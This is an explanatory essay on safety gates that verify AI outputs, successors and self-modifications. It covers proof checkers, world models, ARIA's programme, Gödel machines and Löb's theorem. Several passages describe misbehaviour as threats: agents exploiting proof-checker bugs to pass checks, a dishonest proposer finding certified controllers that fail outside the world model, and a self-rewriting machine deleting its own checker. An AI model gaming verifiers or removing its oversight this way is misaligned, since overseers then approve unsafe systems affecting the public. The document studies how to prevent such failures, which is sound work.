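# Safety Gates That Must Approve New AI Systems or Changes to Themselves

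## What a safety gate checks, and which outputs put it in question

A safety gate is a mechanism that lets an AI system's outputs take effect only if they pass a safety check. Researchers propose such gates for systems that are useful but untrusted. Such a system may be smarter than the people who run it, nobody can determine its aims by inspecting its inner workings, and tests on examples don't establish how it will behave in other cases. With a gate, the operators ask for proof that each output is safe instead of having to determine whether the system is trustworthy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general design.

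The AI system behind the gate is the proposer, and the design assumes nothing about its honesty. The operators supply a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how outputs affect the world. It is often a set of possible dynamics, since nobody knows exactly how the world behaves. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable, for example by setting an upper bound on the probability of harm. The verifier establishes that an output meets the specification relative to the world model. Under the operators' rule, nothing the proposer produces takes effect until the verifier has accepted it.

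The verifier's task comes down to one claim. Let M be the set of dynamics in the world model and ε the highest probability of harm that the specification allows. For a proposed output a, the verifier has to establish that

P_m(harm | a) ≤ ε for every m in M.

This is a claim about the model, so if the real world behaves like none of the members of M, the inequality can hold and people can still come to harm. Adding members to M guards against that, but then the proof has to cover more cases, and more outputs will fail.

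### Hard to find, easy to check

A verifier could do all of this analysis itself, but most designs leave the work to the proposer, which must submit a proof certificate with its output. The certificate is data that lets a simple program confirm a claim about the output. That program, called the proof checker, is the part of the verifier that accepts or rejects certificates. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, an older technique for running other people's software. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes the central tool of proof-carrying code, a compiler that either fails or returns a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. The person running the program checks the proof, so they don't have to trust its author.

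The arrangement works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Someone looking for a proof must choose at every step among many possible next steps, most of which don't lead to a proof. The finished proof contains only the choices that worked, and each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the checker can go through it once without making any choices. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) compares this with the class of problems called NP, where finding a solution to a problem of size n can take around 2ⁿ steps, but checking one takes only some fixed power of n. If n is 100 and checking takes n² steps, finding a solution can take about 10³⁰ steps, while checking it takes 10,000.

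A recent case shows how much faster a computer can check a proof than a person can read it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. At a thousand lines a day, a person would need more than 46 years to read it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

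"Easy" here means easy relative to the length of the proof, and proofs can be very long. *Keel* (2026), a paper on proof-carrying code for small programs that run in the core of an operating system, reports that ExoBPF, an earlier project of the same kind, disbanded after its proofs turned out to be very large. Lean is starting to have the same problem at a larger scale. Its creator, de Moura, warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the current way of running outside checkers will not work for the billion-line libraries that some users now propose.

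### Two ways to be wrong, and what remains on trust

A gate is sound if it never accepts an unsafe output, and complete if it never rejects a safe one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Designers who can't have both give up completeness, because rejecting a safe output wastes money or time, while accepting an unsafe one may kill people.

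Incompleteness is quite ordinary in practice. Sutherland notes that the version of con-leche shipped with Lean at the time declined the Riemann proof because it contained one kind of definition that this version did not support. The proof was correct, and a newer version accepted it. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes CertiBlock, a system that rewrites programs in the teaching language Scratch to make them more efficient. By design, its checker also rejects any rewrite it cannot confirm.

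Soundness depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself establish. For a gate, this includes the proof checker, the logical rules it applies, the compiler and hardware that run it, the world model and the specification. The main appeal of a gate is that the proposer is outside the trusted base. In CertiBlock, 5,352 lines of optimizer and testing code are outside it, so a bug in that code cannot cause a false accept. The checker can still be wrong, and an audit of CertiBlock's checker found false accepts.

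The same thing happened in 2026 with Lean, which relies on a small trusted checker. For years people found very few bugs in the checker that could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in discoveries of such bugs once AI models became good at finding them. Some users began to wonder whether an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has seen no agent try this unless asked. Still, anyone who puts a powerful proposer behind a gate has to plan for it, because searching for certificates the checker will accept is, in effect, also searching for the checker's mistakes.

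A proof checker cannot determine whether a claim is the right one to prove. When the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, it assessed the statement and the proof separately. Programs established that the proof was valid, while the community relied on careful vetting by experts in Lean and number theory to confirm that the statement was correct. That statement takes two lines on top of a well-tested library. A gate's statement is much harder to vet because it contains a world model and a definition of harm.

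### Four outputs that are not plans

A plan or design, such as a schedule or a bridge blueprint, is the easy case for a gate because it does not change after the verifier examines it, and approving it does not change the gate. A powerful AI system can also produce a successor (an AI system that it builds, trains or modifies) or a patch (a proposed change to the verifier, the specification or the world model). Successors and patches each come in two kinds, and each kind raises a problem that a plan does not.

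- A trained model with fixed weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) responds to whatever inputs reach it, so the claim of safety has to cover every input that it may meet.
- An agent that goes on acting, and may build further agents, makes its choices after the gate has approved it.
- A patch to the verifier alters the check that every later output has to pass, so a single bad approval can let through any number of others.
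- A patch to the specification or the world model alters what "safe" means in the check, and a proof under the old meaning does not establish that the new one is right.

AI developers already use AI for this sort of work. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". It adds that this trend, taken far enough, points to a system that designs its own successor, which does not exist yet.

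The best outside evidence on how much AI development has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's wide uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic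 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to speed up research labour perhaps tenfold to double overall progress through labour alone, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calls the figure very uncertain. If she is even roughly right, human reviewers working at the old pace are already falling behind what they would have to review. Developers approve new models mainly on the strength of tests, which, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, can find failures but not rule them out.

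At least one real patch to a verifier has come with a proof. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's heavy supervision, and Lean's older official checker confirmed the proof. By de Moura's figures, con-leche uses 31% fewer instructions than the official checker to check Lean's main mathematical library. Five weeks after it was announced, mathematicians were using it on the Riemann hypothesis.

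### A power grid

In this invented example, all four kinds of output must pass one gate. The operator of a regional power grid has a capable AI system that she does not trust. Her world model is a set of possible dynamics, each combining a pattern of demand over the year, a rate of equipment failure and the physics of current flow through the lines. Her specification is that under each of these dynamics, the probability of a blackout within a year is at most one in ten thousand.

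She first asks for a controller. The AI system proposes a small neural network with fixed weights, which reads demand and line loads every four seconds and sets the output of power stations and batteries. Its certificate could be a formula that defines a region of grid states, plus algebra showing that the grid starts inside the region, that no state inside it is a blackout, and that from any state inside it the controller's next command very probably keeps the grid inside. If no step could leave the region, being inside it would be an invariant, meaning a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. But equipment fails at random, so the certificate can only bound the chance of leaving. A year has 7,884,000 four-second steps, and the chance of leaving at some point in the year is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so a chance of about 1.3 in 100 billion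 per step is low enough. Nobody has a general method for finding such a region, but a proof checker can verify the algebra line by line.

The AI system next proposes an agent that would keep running and design a new controller whenever one was needed, since new wind farms and power lines keep changing the grid. The operator has to decide whether each new controller must go through the gate or the agent may install it directly.

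The next proposed change is a faster proof checker, which would check a controller's certificate in ten minutes instead of the current six hours. If the new checker has a flaw, every controller she approves from then on may be unsafe, and she will see nothing different at the gate.

Last, the AI system proposes a revised demand model. People have begun to charge electric cars in the evening, and the old set of demand patterns doesn't include the resulting surge. The revision adds patterns with the surge and drops some others as obsolete. Dropping patterns makes controllers easier to approve, so the operator wants to know whether those patterns really are obsolete. But her gate has only ever checked controllers against the old set.

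### What it means that a theory proves something

All these certificates are proofs in some formal theory. A formal theory consists of a language, a list of starting assumptions (axioms) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones, all exact enough for a program to apply. A theory "proves X" if some finite list of statements ends in X and each statement in the list is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Riemann proof is a list of this kind. Sutherland's audit found that it depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

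A theory can prove statements that are false. If one of its axioms is false, it proves false statements, and if it contradicts itself, it proves every statement under the usual rules of logic. Inferring that a statement is true from a theory's proof of it therefore requires a further premise, that whatever the theory proves is true. Logicians call this premise a reflection principle. People normally supply it from outside the theory, because they have studied the axioms and believe them. The consistency proof for con-leche likewise assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent.

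This premise causes trouble when an agent that reasons inside the theory needs it, as the grid operator's agent would if it approved its own replacement by proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, an announcement of research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, in a repeating pattern. The tiling problem is that an agent that acts only on proofs, when considering a successor that reasons as it does, must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent theory cannot prove this about itself, so the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself on these grounds.

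## The view that a new AI system is one more output to check

On one view, the grid operator needs no special rule for outputs that are AI systems. A blueprint, a controller and an agent all reach the gate as data, and the verifier has to establish the same inequality for each. A successor may be far harder to check than a blueprint, but on this view the difficulty lies in finding the proof, which is the proposer's job.

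Dalrymple and colleagues come close to stating this view. They write that their approach "remains agnostic" about how developers produced the AI system and how they contain it. If the verifier and the world model together establish that the system, or its output, meets the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody can interpret the system's inner workings. The passage doesn't discuss successors, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose an honest AI system and a dishonest one each design a controller for the grid, and the two controllers are identical, weight for weight. They will send the same commands in the same circumstances, so a proof that one is safe also proves that the other is.

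### What the guarantee covers

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that becomes exact as computation increases. The world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification, and should overestimate them where feasible.

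The formal version of the definition shows why a new AI system fits so easily. It has four parts:

- A policy π is a rule that determines what the system does after each possible sequence of past observations and actions.
- A world model m takes the state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens and what the system observes next.
- A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1.
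- A verifier V computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

For the power grid, ψ could be the highest probability of a blackout within a year, and the permitted range would run from 0 to 0.0001.

The verifier examines a policy, which includes everything the system would do in any history it might meet. A system that learns on the job is still a policy, because what it has learned depends on what it has observed. Writing a program and starting it are actions, and whatever the program does afterwards is one of their effects, so a valid proof about an agent also covers every system it builds, directly or indirectly. If the grid agent installs a bad controller in its seventh month and the controller causes a blackout, the blackout counts against the agent in the original inequality.

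Such a proof would have to cover every program the agent might write, which is a demanding requirement. To reduce what must be proved, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also suggest that the model can leave some behaviour open. For people, it can list a set of possible behaviours without giving their probabilities, and the verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every one of them. The operator could treat an unchecked successor in the same way, by assuming that it may send any command its connections allow. She could then approve the agent only if no such command could cause a blackout, and in practice she would have to cut most of the connections.

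A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. In their example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over the grid's 7,884,000 steps a year, an error rate of one in a billion per step gives a guarantee of about 99.2%, below the 99.99% the operator asked for.

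Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because people can't audit a model inside a neural network. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. Their better reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

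### A workflow that ends in a trained network

The idea of putting a whole AI system through the gate is not a later extension of this research. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, launched a programme on safety gates in 2024, and its founding document already had a trained neural network as the approved output. There Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, asks for more than tests on a finite set of questions. He would prefer to deploy a system only if

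for every C in I, E[unsafe trajectory | C] ≤ p%.

Here C is a set of initial conditions in the place where the system will run, and I is an infinite family of plausible sets. A trajectory is the whole course of events that follows from C. If an unsafe trajectory counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, the expectation E is the rate of unsafe trajectories, and it must be at or below p% for every C in I.

The workflow begins with a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of the day) and adapts copies of it for different jobs. Some copies help write the specification and the world model. They discuss risks and benefits with the public, question scientists, and read papers and data. They then propose patches, and people review every one. Dalrymple would keep these copies at roughly human-level ability, but the system that operators deploy could be strongly superhuman.

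Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding good results, turns another copy into that system, a network that performs the task and is easy to prove things about. A further copy then searches for a certificate that the inequality holds for this network. If a proof fails, the software returns a counterexample or an informative error message, and training can continue from there. The operators deploy the network once a formally verified proof checker has accepted a certificate.

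This process produces a successor, because training has turned one AI system into another. The checker's decision doesn't depend on whether the frontier model was honest or on what happened in the training loop.

Dalrymple also gives an example specification, with a limit of one in ten thousand on the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The verifier has to compare two runs of the world model under the same chance events, one with the controller and one without. The wording matters a lot. If nobody else is balancing a power grid, doing nothing soon causes a blackout, so a controller that cut off the same people would pass.

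Dalrymple's later revision of *Safeguarded AI* (2024) allows weaker guarantees, including estimates that are only certain to become correct with unlimited computation. It also adds a backup policy that performs worse than the main network but has safety guarantees that hold in a wider range of situations. A fast verifier can run alongside the main network and switch to the backup when it cannot confirm that the network is safe. This helps when checking every case in advance would take an exponential amount of computation.

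### Building from verified parts

A proof about a large system is easier to find if the system's parts already have proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) build their proposal in *Provably safe systems* on this principle. Their basic unit is the provably compliant system, which can be hardware, software, a social arrangement or a mixture, and which provably meets a formal specification. Programs often divide into packages, subroutines and functions with their own proofs, which a proof about the whole can use without going through the parts again.

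Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs in such systems will generally not be neural networks, a view they acknowledge is controversial. Networks would do the learning, and other tools would then extract what the networks had learned and write it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because a network's advantage is in how well it learns, not how well it runs. They concede that an AI system might need human-level general intelligence before it could write out its own knowledge as code, which could be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI system examine the first one's network.

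Tegmark and Omohundro's most useful idea for successors is chips that run only programs carrying a proof of compliance. The chips would check every new AI system before running it, whether a person, an approved agent or that agent's successor had written it. The grid agent could not install an unchecked controller, because the control computers would not run it. The proof about the agent would therefore not have to anticipate every controller the agent might design. However, the chips would become part of the trusted base, and any powerful chip outside the scheme would be a way around it, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard.

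Tegmark and Omohundro treat a successor as an ordinary output, but they make an exception for patches to the verifier. They let AI write the code and the proof, but "not the proof-checker". The rules that the hardware enforces can change, but only under higher-level rules, which might specify a voting procedure.

Their argument for requiring proofs starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof in a theory if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the theory's axioms. Computers have finitely many states, they reason, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. This is a good reason to distrust a system for which no proof exists, but it doesn't limit how long a proof may be. In the worst case, a proof has to go through the states one at a time, and a computer with n bits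 of memory has 2ⁿ of them.

### A program that may rewrite its own proof searcher

The Gödel machine has no such exception. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. This proof requirement has the structure of a gate, although Schmidhuber's aim was to maximise a utility function rather than to keep anyone safe.

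The program has two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function. A typical utility function is the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

The searcher runs many small proof-writing programs, and gives more time to those with a higher initial probability. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule to earlier lines, so an invalid step cannot get in. Besides a proof, each program can write a candidate replacement for the machine's code, called switchprog. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a line of the form

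u(run switchprog at time t) > u(keep the current code at time t),

where u is the utility function. The machine then runs switchprog, which can overwrite everything except a few items reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

Schmidhuber proves that any such rewrite is "globally optimal". His proof relies on the fact that the current code, if kept, would go on searching, so the value of keeping it already includes the value of every later rewrite it would find. If switching now is worth more than that, waiting is not worthwhile. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and "optimal" means better than waiting, as judged by the machine's own axioms and utility function. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a rewrite can be provably optimal and still turn out badly.

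People often asked Schmidhuber what would stop a useful first rewrite from leading to a destructive second one. He answered that the first rewrite's utility depends on all its consequences, including later rewrites, so a proof that it is useful already covers them. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they ask for a world model that covers all future effects. Both approaches need one initial proof to cover every later system, but critics of the Gödel machine use Löb's theorem to argue that this is impossible when the later systems also act on proofs.

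Schmidhuber gives several examples of what the machine might change. It could replace its axioms with theorems derived from them, to save time. It could change its utility function, but only if the new one were provably better according to the old one. It could also double the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher. He thinks it may be easy to prove that this last change is worthwhile, since the machine only has to show that the gain exceeds a negligible loss, without calculating either utility. The grid operator's faster proof checker is a change of this kind.

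Another of his examples is more worrying for anyone who wants a gate. In some environments, the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, so it may delete its proof searcher, and it would have a valid proof supporting the deletion. To preserve the check, a designer would have to make keeping it part of the machine's goal.

The machine must also skip any improvement that it cannot prove useful with the time and memory it has, so, like other gates, it is incomplete. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, and remarks that without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness "humans cannot do much either". This underestimates humans, because engineers constantly make changes based on tests and experience. Whether they should accept the lack of a guarantee depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

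### ARIA changes course

ARIA's programme was going to test part of this view by training a network that could pass a gate. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning work because he now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the team was supposed to create. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected.

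By May 2026, Nora Ammann had succeeded him as programme director. That month she published a new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, which confirmed that ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives a related reason for the change. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but events had ruled this out, and anyone who can download such a model can run it without a gate.

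These reasons mostly concern time and politics, and they don't show that the workflow would have failed. But the programme's main aim is no longer to train a controller and certify it for an important system, which would have been the strongest evidence for the workflow. Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She considers learned certificates a promising alternative. A computer finds these certificates by training, and a small checker then confirms them.

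Ammann also qualifies the claim that the proposer's trustworthiness doesn't matter. The programme still assumes that AI agents can help without being trusted blindly. But how much they can help, she writes, depends on how aligned and reliable they are, so the programme keeps monitoring whether alignment methods still work on more capable models. This matters because if AI helps write the world model and the specification, the proof checker will not catch a subtle slant in them. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in these two parts as proof search improves, and wants people to audit them carefully.

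In his 2025 interview, Dalrymple commented only once on AI systems changing the gate's own tools. He wanted the toolkit to support human oversight of long AI research projects and to be "extensible by AI systems themselves". He did not explain what would have to be proved about an extension, or who would approve it.

### Evidence from the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof shows that in mathematics, a trusted checker can now verify the work of an untrusted searcher on a very large scale. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that by the day after the proof's release he had compiled all 175,187 of its files and replayed every one through Lean's official checker. The independent checker nanoda had also checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend, and neither checker had found an error. Rubinstein ran these checks with the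 help of Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same AI that had found the proof, but he published his scripts, so anyone can repeat the checks. According to the Lean community blog, dozens of people compiled the files and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Lean's mathematical library.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. On 22 November, Rubinstein posted a second draft of a guide for human readers that he wrote with three AI systems. The 265-page draft still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. So mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a complete account that a person could follow. This strongly supports the claim that people can rely on an output without trusting or understanding whatever produced it, provided they know exactly what the proof has to establish.

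For a gate, the hard part is writing a good enough world model. No fact about the physical world could show that the definition of the function in the Riemann hypothesis is mistaken, but the grid operator's demand patterns are guesses about what people will do, and they could be wrong. The success in mathematics is therefore no evidence that anyone can write a good enough world model, however long the proofs become.

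Better proof search may even make errors in the model more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm can track real harm in normal situations and fail once a powerful system optimises for it. The same can happen with a world model. An honest proposer might produce a controller that exploits a gap in the model by accident, but a dishonest one can search for controllers that are safe under every demand pattern in the model and cause a blackout under one it omits, such as the evening surge from electric cars. Each of these controllers would come with a valid certificate, and a proposer that is better at searching will find more of them. The operator can therefore ignore who designed a controller only to the extent that her world model is right.

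## The view that approving a reasoning successor brings back the tiling problem

Even if the grid operator's world model were perfect, her gate could still be unable to approve a good agent. Suppose the agent designs new controllers and installs one only after finding a proof that it is safe, in the same formal theory T that the gate uses. The gate has to establish in advance that this agent will never install a dangerous controller. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued that the obvious reasoning for this conclusion cannot be a proof in T. Their work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, where others soon developed the argument further.

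### From "proved safe" to "safe"

Call the system that does the approving the parent. It can be a gate, or an AI system that is considering its own replacement. The parent and its successor follow the same rule, which is to take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. Switching the successor on is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof in T that doing so is safe. The natural argument has three steps:

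1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. Whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe, and so is switching it on.

Anyone who believes T's theorems would accept this at once. But the parent acts only on proofs in T, so it needs step 2 as a theorem of T. In full, T would have to prove, for every action b:

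if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

This is the reflection principle for T, limited to claims about safety. By Löb's theorem, T can prove such an implication only if it already proves the conclusion, "b is safe". So if T proves the implication for every b, it also proves that every b is safe. T would then prove that the grid agent can safely disconnect every power station at once, and the successor's rule would permit it. If T also proves that this is dangerous, as any useful theory of the grid would, T is inconsistent.

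MIRI's researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who had attended MIRI's workshops, explains in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) that it is odd because the AI system cannot justify, by its own rules, the trust its designers place in proofs in T. The designers must have that trust, or they would have given the system a different theory.

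### Why the parent has to reason in general terms

The parent needs the implication only for the actions that the successor will really take, but a parent that could work out those actions for every situation would gain little from a successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper in which Fallenstein and her colleague Nate Soares argue that an agent must reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* recalls that Vinge stressed how hard it is for people to predict what smarter-than-human agents will do.

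*Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, and concluded from this that it would try to win and would be good at it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Existing program verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying the general would be a different kind of problem, because the general has far more freedom to invent unexpected strategies.

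Under the principle, a parent can't predict every action its successor will take, but it can sometimes prove a limit on those actions without predicting any of them. Deep Blue's programmers could have examined its move-generating routine and proved that it would make only legal moves, even if it reasoned badly. The tiling argument applies when no such limit would both guarantee safety and leave the successor useful. In that case, the parent's only reason to believe an action is safe is that the successor has proved it safe.

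### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. Write □A for the statement "T proves A". The theorem is:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

Löb's theorem is surprising because □A → A seems harmless. It means only that if the theory proves A, then A is true. One would expect a good theory to prove this for many statements it cannot settle, but by the theorem it cannot prove this for any of them.

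*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the three conditions the proof depends on. They hold for any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and has axioms a program can recognise, if □ expresses provability in the standard way.

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A. A program can check the proof of A, and T can reproduce that check.
- Axiom K: T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. Someone who has a proof of A → B and a proof of A can join them into a proof of B.
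- Axiom 4: T proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, but now as a statement that T itself proves.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can encode sentences and proofs as numbers, so a theory about numbers can express claims about its own proofs. For any statement A, there is a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then A". More exactly, T proves that L is equivalent to □L → A.

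Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following lines:

1. L → (□L → A), because of what L means.
2. □L → (□□L → □A), by applying necessitation to line 1 and then using axiom K twice.
3. □L → □A, because □L already implies □□L by axiom 4.
4. □L → A, from line 3 and the assumption that T proves □A → A.
5. L, because line 4 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
6. □L, by applying necessitation to line 5.
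7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

The proof uses no facts about A, so it works equally well if A is "disconnecting every power station is safe" or "0 = 1". If A is "0 = 1", the assumption means that T never proves a contradiction, so a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The difficulty also arises outside theories of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use become inconsistent in the same way once sentences can refer to themselves. Several of these logics include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as □A → A.

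### A gate that has to approve another gate

A fuller version of the argument comes from Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, and its model is close to a safety gate. An agent has a fallback policy, which can be as simple as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which the designers do not fully trust. After an observation o, the suggester may propose an action a together with a proof in T that

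EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

where EU is expected utility. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it follows the fallback policy. "Safe" here means "at least as good as the fallback".

Now the suggester proposes that the agent rewrite itself into a new agent of the same design, with a new suggester, a new fallback policy and a theory T′. To justify this, Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove three things. The first two are that the action installs the new agent and that following the new fallback policy would be at least as good as following the old one. These are claims about the world, and a good suggester might find proofs of them. The third is that whatever T′ proves is true. With all three, the agent can justify the change and rewrite itself.

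If T′ is the same theory as T and T proves the assumption about T′, then by Löb's theorem T also proves that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback policy, and therefore that the policy is "the worst of all possible policies". If T is instead a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, it does not prove the assumption, so the agent cannot use this argument to justify even a minor rewrite that leaves its design intact.

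Giving the agent the missing premise as an axiom can lead it to put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually, but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The agent reasons like this at every step and never presses the button.

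An agent that uses ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites also blocks this mistake, and any repair that lets agents rely more on their successors must still prevent it. An agent can make the same mistake without formal proofs if it has enough trust in what it will conclude later. Fallenstein and Soares note that a probabilistic system that Christiano and colleagues designed, partly to overcome the obstacle, runs into almost the same paradox. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the aim of this line of research as reasoning about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism".

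### Giving the successor a weaker theory

The simplest way to avoid this problem is for the successor to use a weaker theory than its parent, because a theory can prove that the theorems of some weaker theories are true. A stronger theory would not help. If T′ proves everything that T proves, then a proof in T that all of T′'s theorems are true would also prove that all of T's are, which Löb's theorem rules out if T is consistent.

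Fallenstein and Soares, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, describe a sequence of theories. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axioms stating that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the current agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another in this way. Even a rewrite that only makes a sorting routine faster takes one step down the sequence. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ does not.

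Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, but seven is only an example. Someone who believes that all of ZFC's theorems are true has the same reason to believe the theorems at every level above ZFC. If the operator started at level one trillion, an agent that rewrote itself every second would take about 31,700 years to run out of levels, so the end of the chain hardly matters in practice for a power grid.

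Other drawbacks are harder to avoid. Two agents at the same level cannot rely on each other's conclusions, however similar they are, and the designers must limit the number of generations before they know how many they will need. An infinite starting level would not remove the limit. Infinite levels are numbered with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past the finite, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. Logicians have found more technical repairs that avoid the descent, though these also have drawbacks.

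### An assistant that only proves theorems

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) separates several problems that are easy to confuse. He imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a statement A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine still cannot act, because it knows only that the theory proves A and has no proof that A is true. The machine has to fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it knows in advance that the proof will pass.

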